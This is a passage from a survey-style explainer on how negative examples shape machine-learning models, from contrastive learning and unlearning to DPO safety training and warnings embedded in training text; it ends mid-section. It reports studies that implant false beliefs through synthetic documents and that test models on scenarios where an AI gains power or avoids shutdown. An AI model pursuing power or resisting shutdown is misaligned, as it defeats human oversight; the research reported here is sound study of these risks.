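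The source of the negatives can create a shortcut, as an experiment by van den Oord and colleagues shows. They trained a network on speech recordings by having it distinguish what came next in a recording from a set of negatives. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the network's representations. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers, 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, and 65.2% when they came only from the same recording. Accuracy was probably lowest with various speakers because the network could often identify the right answer by the voice, so it had less need to represent the sounds.

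Developers now often ask a language model to write hard negatives, which can supply kinds of mistake that the available documents lack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, found that these can do more harm than good. They trained retrievers on "mined" negatives, which are high-ranking documents without a relevance label, on negatives that a language model had written, and on a mixture. The scores below measure how near the top of the results a retriever places relevant documents, with 100 the best possible:

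| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with Zhang and colleagues' method | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

The near-zero scores suggest that the retriever had learned to recognise machine-written text, which is useless at test time, when the retriever has to choose among ordinary documents. In the mixed training, a generated negative at first counted about 1.3 times as much as a mined one. By the end it counted less than a two-hundredth as much, while the mined negatives remained hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that the generated negatives were still doing damage by then, because the updates they produced remained large but went less and less in the direction of better relevance judgements.

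Many of the generated negatives were also poor in content. About 24% of them clustered separately from every other kind of document, and these tended to be vague background text or to drift off topic. The better ones stayed close to the relevant document but changed a specific fact, such as the person or the date.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CausalNeg, deliberately builds the better kind of negative. A language model lists the requirements a document meets in answering a query, then rewrites the document to violate one of them. This is close to Winston's near miss, with the list of requirements in place of his description of the blocks. But the rewritten document can also sound machine-written, which adds a second difference. CausalNeg therefore adds a term to the training loss that spreads the generated negatives across the range of similarities, so that similarity reveals less about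 whether a document is generated or mined. The method beat mined negatives on all four tests, by 1.0 to 3.0 points.

### Can a network learn without any negatives?

Contrastive learning needs negatives to prevent *collapse*, in which a network represents every input with the same point. If training only pulled positive pairs together, collapse would be a perfect solution. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) explains that having to pick the right item from among negatives rules this solution out.

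Several newer methods avoid collapse without negatives. *Wittgenstein and Hegel 'Embedded' in Metric Learning* mistakenly cites SimCLR as one of them. Robinson and colleagues describe SimCLR as using the other images in each batch as negatives.

BYOL, short for "Bootstrap Your Own Latent", learns without negative examples. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2020. It uses two networks, each of which sees a differently altered version of the same image. The first learns to predict the second's output. The second doesn't learn from the prediction error, and its weights are a running average of the first network's weights. If both networks gave the same output for every image, a failure called collapse, the prediction would be perfect. The loss therefore doesn't rule out collapse, but training doesn't normally end there. SimSiam, a simpler successor, drops the running average and still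 avoids collapse, provided that the prediction error adjusts only the side making the prediction. Why this works is harder to explain than why negatives work, and researchers have proposed several accounts.

VICReg, another successor, prevents collapse more directly by adding a penalty whenever the network's outputs vary too little across a batch of images. The penalty acts as an exclusion rule, "do not represent everything the same way", and replaces many individual negatives.

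These methods show that a network can learn useful representations without negative examples, but not that it can learn the boundary of a category without them. To test a representation, researchers commonly freeze the network and train a simple classifier on labelled images, as Chuang and colleagues did. The classifier does learn from negative examples, because every image labelled "dog" is a negative example of "cat".

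### When people think a negative was chosen to help

Far-fetched negatives teach a contrastive network almost nothing, but they can make people considerably more willing to extend a category. In *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) told students that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain and asked how likely it was that Nirvana's does too. Across this and similar questions, the average answer was 35%. When the students also learned that the sound of a falling rock does not elicit them, the average rose to 54%.

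A second experiment with animals gave a similar but smaller effect. Students who knew that dogs have some property became more willing to attribute it to donkeys when they heard that magpies lack it. The students also wrote down what they thought the rule was. Rules covering a whole class, such as "mammals", outnumbered narrower ones by about two to one when students had only the positive example, and by six to one when they also had the negative one.

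Whether this inference is reasonable depends on how the negative example was chosen. Suppose the learner in the earlier number problem is deciding between "5 to 7" and "1 to 7" and hears that 8 is out. If someone drew 8 at random from all ten numbers and then looked up its label, the example supports both candidates equally. If someone drew it at random from only the numbers that are out, it favours "1 to 7", because 8 would be one of three such numbers under that candidate and one of seven under "5 to 7". This second way of choosing gives a probabilistic reason for the default "take the largest candidate".

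If the teacher is trying to be helpful, the learner has a stronger reason to infer a broad category from a distant negative example. A teacher who wanted to convey "classical music" would have given Metallica as the exception. One who gives a falling rock instead probably means that all music counts.

Voorspoels and colleagues tested this explanation with 200 people online. One group heard that earlier participants had chosen the negative facts because they were helpful. The other group picked one of 49 face-down cards and believed its fact was random. Both groups saw the same negatives. In the first group, the negative widened people's generalisations by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect. In the second, the difference was 0.07, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect. The groups also got different practice and filler questions, to make each story believable, so the stated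 source of the negatives was not the only difference between them, but the result still fits the researchers' explanation well.

InfoNCE has no term for why someone chose a negative. It gives almost no weight to an easy negative such as a falling rock. This is sensible when the negatives are random, but it wastes information when an expert has picked them to mark a boundary. People do infer a reason from the choice, but they can infer the wrong one. Someone who reads a rule that forbids only an extreme case may conclude that milder cases are allowed, when the author simply hadn't thought of them.

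### Plausible wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared kinds of negatives for language models. They trained two versions of one model separately so that they could vary positives and negatives independently, which is difficult with a method like DPO that trains on pairs. The "positive head" was trained to give high probability to correct answers, and the "negative head" to give high probability to *wrong* ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined system, called Likra, subtracts the negative head's log-probability for each option from the positive head's and picks the option with the highest result.

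The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model started at 60.0%. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised its score to 66.3%, and adding a negative head trained on the same number of wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, where just eight training updates added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average.

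Likra's advantage doesn't seem to come from having twice as many examples. A version trained only on wrong answers, with the untrained model as its positive head, followed a similar curve and also did much better than training on correct answers. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the science needed for the test questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned most of it in its initial training, and that the wrong answers helped to separate that knowledge from other plausible answers.

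More plausible wrong answers helped more. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the researchers used either a wrong option from the same question ("salt water"), a wrong answer to a different science question ("reduce the energy requirements"), or text from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, which would be surprising if negative examples worked only by marking a nearby boundary.

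Hamdan and Yuret also compared the probabilities the two heads assigned to answers to the test questions. Training the positive head on correct answers made correct answers more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. The negative head made plausible wrong answers much more probable and correct answers less so, although this training included no correct answers. The difference between the heads therefore separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones far better than the positive head alone.

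The negative head might have learned a shortcut, such as how exam writers phrase wrong options. That cannot fully explain the ARC results, because wrong answers borrowed from other science questions have the same phrasing and helped less. The concern is more serious for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text. Likra raised the same model's score on it from 83.2% to 96.3%, but language models wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. The negative head could therefore have learned to recognise machine-written text, much as Zhang and colleagues' retrievers seem to have done.

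Exam questions also remove the main danger of hard negatives, because exam writers have already made sure that the tempting options are wrong. Each question has one correct answer among a few options, and the negative head only has to help choose it. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that the two-headed design is hard to use for writing text.

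## Can a language model be trained on bad answers alone?

Hamdan and Yuret's system chooses among answers that an exam writer supplied, but a chatbot has to write its own. Negative-only training makes bad answers less likely without showing the model any answers that a person has approved. Whether the method works depends on which other answers become more likely instead.

### Where the probability goes

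Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.3. If training could delete the wrong answer and leave the odds among the others unchanged, the probability of each remaining answer would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, and the right answer would rise to 0.75. If the right answer had started at 0.001, the same deletion would raise it only to 0.0025, and the model would nearly always give some other wrong answer.

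In practice, training adjusts a model in small steps. A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) calculate how the scores change when training penalises the probability *p* of a token in a wrong answer. That token's score falls in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), and every other token's score rises in proportion to *p* times that other token's probability.

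Tokens that were already likely therefore gain more than a proportional share of the probability. The table shows one large training step that lowers the probability of a token that starts at 0.6. The last column shows the result if the other tokens all grew by the same factor.

| | Before | Change in score | After | With equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised token | 0.600 | −0.24 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
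| Likely alternative | 0.300 | +0.18 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
| Less likely alternative | 0.099 | +0.06 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Rare alternative | 0.001 | +0.0006 | 0.00107 | 0.00124 |

The likely alternative gains 28% and the rare one 7%. The rare token gains less from this step than it would from simple deletion, even if it is the right one.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor (1 − *p*) helps preserve the model's grammar. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is still mostly grammatical, and the penalty hardly changes tokens the model is almost certain of. But this also makes mistakes the model is confident in harder to correct. At *p* = 0.99, the push against a token is 0.0099, about 1/24 of the push at *p* = 0.6.

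Many methods penalise the *logarithm* of the probability, which removes the first factor of *p*. The push against the bad token is then 1 − *p*, so it is strongest when the token is already unlikely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to its top answer, 0.15 to a better one and 0.001 to a bad one that training penalises. One large step cuts the bad answer to 0.0002, raises the top answer to 0.89 and lowers the better answer to 0.09. The bad answer had at most 0.001 to lose, so most of the top answer's gain came from the better answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and notes that updates against an output are common in fine-tuning, including DPO and reinforcement learning.

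### Penalising repetition

An early method of this kind addressed repetition in language models' output. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model continue passages by always choosing the most probable next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

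loss = −log *p*(true next token) − α Σ log(1 − *p*(*c*))

The sum runs over the negative candidates *c*, which are all the tokens that appeared earlier in the passage, except the true next one. Nobody has to label them. The penalty shrinks to zero as *p*(*c*) does, so making an already unlikely token even less likely reduces the penalty very little.

Unlikelihood training also uses positive examples, because human text supplies the correct next word at every position. It needs them because human writers often reuse words. In the researchers' data, 49% of the true next words had already appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 62% of the model's predictions. Penalizing every earlier word, with no exemption for the true one, would have penalized the correct word about half the time.

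The researchers also penalised repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. Half of the updates applied this penalty, and the other half were ordinary ones. Repetition fell substantially in under 1,500 updates. Human evaluators preferred the model's text to text from an ordinary model using either of two popular methods for reducing repetition during generation.

### Unlearning and the collapse of the model

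Negative-only training is easier to justify when the aim is to remove something. In *machine unlearning*, developers want a model to behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private records. The obvious method, called *gradient ascent*, is to train the model to minimise the log-probability of each unwanted text instead of maximising it.

Training a model only to make bad answers less likely is a problem because a log-probability has no minimum. Cutting a probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers its logarithm from −2.3 to −6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion lowers it to −20.7. Training can therefore always improve the loss by lowering the probability further, even after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that forgetting improved briefly under gradient ascent and then got worse, while the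 model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it ended up writing gibberish.

Their method, NPO, takes the DPO loss and deletes the winner's term:

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (π / π_ref)^β)

Here π is the policy's probability for the unwanted answer and π_ref is the reference model's. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β), which starts at 1. With β at 1, the weight drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.002 at a thousandth. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly as the answer becomes less probable, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

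Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

NPO was tested on TOFU, a set of invented biographies of 200 authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters was trained on all of them, and each method was then used to make it forget some of the authors. The result was compared with a model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. A method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models at the 5% level, which is weaker than showing that they behave alike. When 5% of the authors had to be forgotten, only versions of NPO passed. The baselines that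 failed included gradient ascent, DPO, KTO and training the model to reply "I don't know".

When forgetting 10% of the authors, only one version succeeded while largely preserving the model's usefulness, and it combined negative examples with a *retain loss*, which is ordinary training on the biographies the model should keep. The retain loss helped the model stay useful, and a moderate weight on it also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retained biographies preserve the style and structure of an answer while NPO removes the facts. They had to weight the retain loss five times as heavily as the NPO term to forget half the authors, and twelve times as heavily to forget 90%.

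NPO uses its reference model only to measure how far an answer's probability has fallen, not to indicate what should replace it. When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the best version wrote a fluent answer with the wrong facts. That counts as success in unlearning, because a model that had never seen the author's biography would also make something up. But a chatbot that has unlearned a dangerous answer about a baby's fever needs to give a safe answer instead.

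### Self-written answers in place of approved ones

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot less harmful using bad answers as the only human-labelled examples. They argue that people recognise bad answers more reliably than good ones, and they found a lot of toxic material among the "preferred" answers in existing safety data.

Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization or D2O, keeps the form of DPO but replaces the winner with several answers that the model wrote itself, 11 per prompt in the main experiments:

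loss = −log σ(β × average log-ratio of the self-written answers − α × log-ratio of the bad answer)

Each log-ratio compares the policy with a reference model, as in DPO. The self-written answers keep the model close to answers it could already produce while training pushes it away from the bad answer. Averaging over them reduces the damage if one is harmful.

The researchers trained Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 14,000 prompts. Two reward models scored its answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. GPT-4 also compared them with the original Alpaca's answers, and ties did not count as wins.

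| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on the full human dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO on bad and self-written answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without self-written answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
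| D2O without special instructions for writing them | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, even though DPO used many times as many human labels. Two human annotators rated answers to 200 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They also found D2O's answers the least harmful, and about as helpful as those from DPO trained on the full dataset.

The last two rows show where the improvement came from. Without the self-written answers, the loss is the same as NPO's apart from a constant, and most of the benefit disappears. The model wrote those answers under varied instructions, including moral ones, meant to make them more diverse and less harmful. Removing the instructions hurt even more, leaving D2O barely better than the original model. So although the labelled examples were all negative, the method also relied on a general description of good behaviour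 and a model able to follow it.

Even with this help, helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17. In a further test on a different model, Phi-3-mini, the researchers added high-quality positive answers filtered by GPT-4o. Harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This result fits Cheng's exemption for helpfulness better than Yang and colleagues' results did.

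### Learning mathematics from mistakes

The strongest results for negative-only training come from mathematics. Zhu and colleagues split the usual form of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a program marks each solution +1 or −1, into two methods. *Positive sample reinforcement* updates the model only on its correct solutions, and *negative sample reinforcement* only on its incorrect ones, making every token in them less probable. Neither method uses solutions written by people.

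The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with eight attempts at each problem. They then measured how often the model solved a new problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was correct. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
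|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising mistakes alone nearly matched the standard algorithms on the first attempt at MATH. It also kept the model's solutions varied, whereas reinforcing correct solutions made the model repeat the ones it had already found, so extra attempts helped less. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less informative because the competition has 30 problems a year, and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

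On MATH, the untrained model and the model trained on mistakes solved the same share of problems within 256 attempts. Negative training made the model find solutions sooner, but there is no sign that it let the model solve new problems. A second experiment supports this reading, because penalising mistakes was enough to bring out an ability that Qwen3-4B already had. In its "thinking" mode, Qwen3-4B reasons at length and solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. The researchers trained it with this mode switched off. Penalising mistakes brought it to 94.0%, while reinforcing correct solutions didn't improve it at all.

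Here, the model's earlier training takes the place of positive examples, because it has already made good solutions fairly probable. The method also avoids the collapse seen in unlearning, because it penalises only solutions that the model has just written. As the model makes a mistake less often, the method penalises it less often, and the penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

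Training a language model on bad answers alone still requires knowledge of good ones. To mark a solution wrong, a program needs the right answer or a way to test for it. This is easy in mathematics, where problem sets come with answers. It is harder for a question from a worried parent, because someone who can reliably reject every bad reply already has a good grasp of what makes a reply acceptable.

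### When the model is weak in the subject

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mirage or Method?* whether these results depend on what a model can already do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics and on logic puzzles, using both kinds of solution or just one. The scores below are percentages. SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of puzzle.

| Model and test | Before | Both kinds | Incorrect only | Correct only |
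|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Penalising mistakes taught the two models nothing on SynLogic, which neither could do at first, but reinforcing their rare successes taught them a lot. Negative-only training also lowered Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a broader set of reasoning tasks, from 38.6 to 34.2.

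A simplified example helps explain the difference. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 1.5% of the time, and its other attempts are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers. Eliminating one wrong answer raises the chance of the right one from 1.50% to 1.51%, while rewarding a correct solution raises that chance directly.

Part of the gap may come from the training algorithm. Wu and colleagues used DAPO, which compares each solution with the average for its group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is below average, so the model learns nothing from them. Zhu and colleagues gave every mistake a score of −1, so their method could still learn from such a group. The SynLogic result therefore doesn't show how well their method would work on puzzles the model always gets wrong, though the arithmetic gives little reason to expect good results.

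Wu and colleagues also trained the same models with rewards assigned at random. Qwen's score on MATH500 still rose from 40.8 to 57.5, so more than half of its 28-point gain from negative-only training might not have depended on information about which solutions were wrong. Llama's score fell to 26.8 with random rewards but rose to 36.9 with penalties for mistakes. Its modest gain is therefore clearer evidence than Qwen's that the model learned from negatives, even though Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak in mathematics.

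Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern, because similar effects appeared on a set of puzzles called Operation, which neither model could complete from memory. Negative-only training raised Llama's score on these puzzles from 60.4 to 67.2, but random rewards raised it to 69.2, so we can learn little about negatives from this case.

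### How the role of negatives changes during training

The analysis of a single step also does not show whether negatives keep pushing a model in a consistent direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They collected the finished model's answers to a set of prompts, then went back to earlier versions of the model and calculated whether the next update would make those answers more or less probable. Because gradients add up, they could do this separately for the positive and negative parts of an update.

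With NPO, the negative updates pushed the model towards its final answers at every version checked. Bad answers alone can therefore give training a steady direction, though the final answers need not be good. Some agreement between the updates and the final answers is unsurprising, because there were no other updates.

Negative updates had different effects when the training also included positive ones. In DPO, the preferred answers had most of the effect on prompts like those in the training data. On related prompts from a different dataset, the rejected answers pushed the model away from the final answers at first and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates mostly offset the positive ones, which fits the idea that negative updates keep a model from settling too early on one kind of solution. Wang and colleagues used these findings to vary the strength of negative updates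 during training, and report better results than the standard methods on preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

### When good answers fall with the bad

Pairing each bad answer with a good one doesn't always keep the good answer's probability from falling, since DPO can lower the probability of both. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the good answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. This may be harmless if the probability moves to other good answers, but sometimes the probability moves to answers that mean the opposite.

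They showed this with single prompts and one-word answers. After a model had learned to give the preferred word, they used DPO to train it to prefer that word to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
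| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

The worst outcomes came when the two words were similar in meaning. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the vectors a model uses to represent words. A word's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state, and DPO moves that state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for how common a word is as a short reply. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−3, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2). The negation they share cancels out, so training on this pair does not push the model to keep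 it. A step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2 and lowers the score of "Never" by 2, but it raises the score of "Yes" by 4.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

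An update on one prompt can also affect the answers to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies the refusal of harmless requests, uses a formula in which the size of this spillover depends on how far the answers to the two prompts rely on the same parameters in the same way. For example, "Monitor the child at home" might be a bad reply to a question about a feverish newborn but a good reply to one about a five-year-old with a mild cold. If the network processes the two questions similarly, penalizing the reply to the first will probably make the same reply to the second less likely.

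One remedy restores positive training by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability. Razin and colleagues instead removed training pairs whose answers the model represents too similarly. To score each pair, they summed the model's internal vectors over each answer, took the dot product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding the fine-tuning term. Measures based on shared words failed to identify the harmful pairs.

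Pairs that are too different also cause problems, because a rejected answer that is already very improbable can cause squeezing. DPO reduces the weight of a pair once the model ranks it correctly, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that this reduction is often too small for such easy negatives. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser to limit squeezing. Another approach is to use harder negatives. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses them to train the main model.

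These remedies can conflict. Plausible mistakes reduce the risk of squeezing but are more likely to resemble good answers, so a filter that removes similar pairs may discard them.

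## Can describing bad behaviour to a model teach it that behaviour?

Negative-only training makes a bad answer less probable. The same answer can also appear in ordinary training text, in a document that describes it or warns against it. Training on a document makes each of its tokens more probable after the ones before it. Suppose a document reads, "Never tell the parent of a feverish newborn to wait a week before calling a doctor." Training on it makes "wait a week before calling a doctor" more probable after the opening words. The word "never" is only part of the context for that advice, and no term in the loss makes the advice less probable in any context.

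This is harmless if the model learns to produce the advice only inside warnings. But neural networks generalise, so the advice could also become more probable as a reply to a parent. Only experiments can show which happens.

### Code marked "do not use"

Enkhbayar (2025) tested this with insecure computer code in *Learning from Negative Examples*, a single-author study that uses only small models. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with different kinds of material about security flaws. The trained models then wrote code for new tasks, such as querying a database or checking a password.

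| Material mixed with clean code | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with the warning format |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code marked "DO NOT USE" or similar | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

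Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is not statistically significant. The paper doesn't state how many outputs were compared, but all six rates for vulnerable code are multiples of 1/30, so there may have been only 30 per condition. In that case, the warnings could have lowered the rate by as much as 27 percentage points without the test detecting it. The difference from the untrained model is much more certain, since the rate more than quadrupled.

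Every output from the model trained on warnings contained the warning format. The model had learned to write the warnings itself, so the experiment doesn't show what it would write without one. Almost a quarter of these outputs had the warning format but no vulnerable code, so the link between the two was weaker than Enkhbayar suggests.

To find out why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar examined a different model, Gemma-2-2B, with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. One feature, associated with code execution, had a strength of 150–180 when the model produced vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it produced safe code. A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal activity to spot vulnerable code without a warning, also recognised vulnerable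 code with a warning, with full confidence. Enkhbayar infers that the model represents describing a flaw and committing it in the same way. But the code is vulnerable in both cases, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. Findings from Gemma also can't directly explain Llama's behaviour.

When the model began with a conversational phrase such as "Here is an example", the classifier did worse, and its confidence that vulnerable code was present fell to about 0.10.

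Enkhbayar tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Prompts.** Safety instructions, playing a security expert and reasoning about security first had no effect. Telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate of vulnerable code from 7% to 20%. Telling it that its training might be compromised cut the rate to 0%, although the paper's introduction describes prompting as a uniform failure. If the starting rate was again 7%, this improvement was small.
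- **Switching off features while the model writes.** Setting four suspect features to zero left the rate at 88%.
- **Switching off features during further training.** Fine-tuning with the features held at zero brought the rate down to 0%, at a modest cost to general coding ability.

Enkhbayar did not test the more obvious remedy of penalising the vulnerable code.

### Documents marked as false

Larger experiments on factual claims support the same conclusion. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true. They then tested whether it answered questions as if the claim were true. In one test, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified the false parts.

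The notices weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model to assess the documents, it easily recognised them as false, so it could understand the notices but did not apply them when learning from the documents.

Slocum and colleagues also tried replacing the documents with chats, each preceded by an instruction that listed the false claims, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model did not believe the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but did not prevent it. The researchers suspect that training on the chats changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers, though they did not test this explanation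 directly.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) repeated the comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, using strongly worded notices before and after each document. The table gives the share of answers that treated the invented content as false.

| Training | Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold | An invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
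| Documents marked fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unmarked documents, with edited gradients | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The notices made no consistent difference. Penman's remedy, in the last row, is a set of small networks that alter the training gradient while the model learns from a document. Penman built them using documents about roughly 4,000 invented subjects. For each subject, Penman told a copy of the model that the documents were fictional and recorded its answers to questions about the subject. The small networks then learned to alter gradients so that a model trained on the documents without being told they were fictional would answer in the same way.

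Penman also tried a simpler method in two cases, and it worked in both. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy of the model that treats the documents as fictional. The resulting model treated the claims as false at least 90% of the time. Both remedies depend on examples of good answers about false material, which a notice does not provide.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

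If a warning doesn't stop a model from learning what it warns about, developers might prefer to delete the material. Several studies have tested deleting such material from the data used in *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text about AI. They asked each model to choose between two actions in scenarios where the bad action would help an AI system gain power, avoid shutdown or the like. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. Only for the article questions had they also generated documents in which AI systems faced similar situations and behaved well or badly. The table gives the rate of bad choices before any further training.

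| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the article questions, adding positive examples lowered the rate by 36 points, while removing text lowered it by 14. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Adding negative examples did some harm on the article questions but none on the others.

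The comparison is a little uneven. The filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so it didn't isolate the effect of removing only the negative discussion. Many of the "positive" documents also contained negatives, because they described an AI system that considered the bad action and explained why it chose the other one. They may have worked partly because they showed the model what to avoid together with what to do instead.

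The advantage lasted through later training on conversations and preference pairs. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added positives chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. More surprisingly, the model with added negatives also behaved better than the ordinary model after this later training. The models were small and answered two-option questions, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat runs and measure chance variation.

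Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar benefit from bad text. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity and scored the output from 0 to 100 on prompts about demographic groups:
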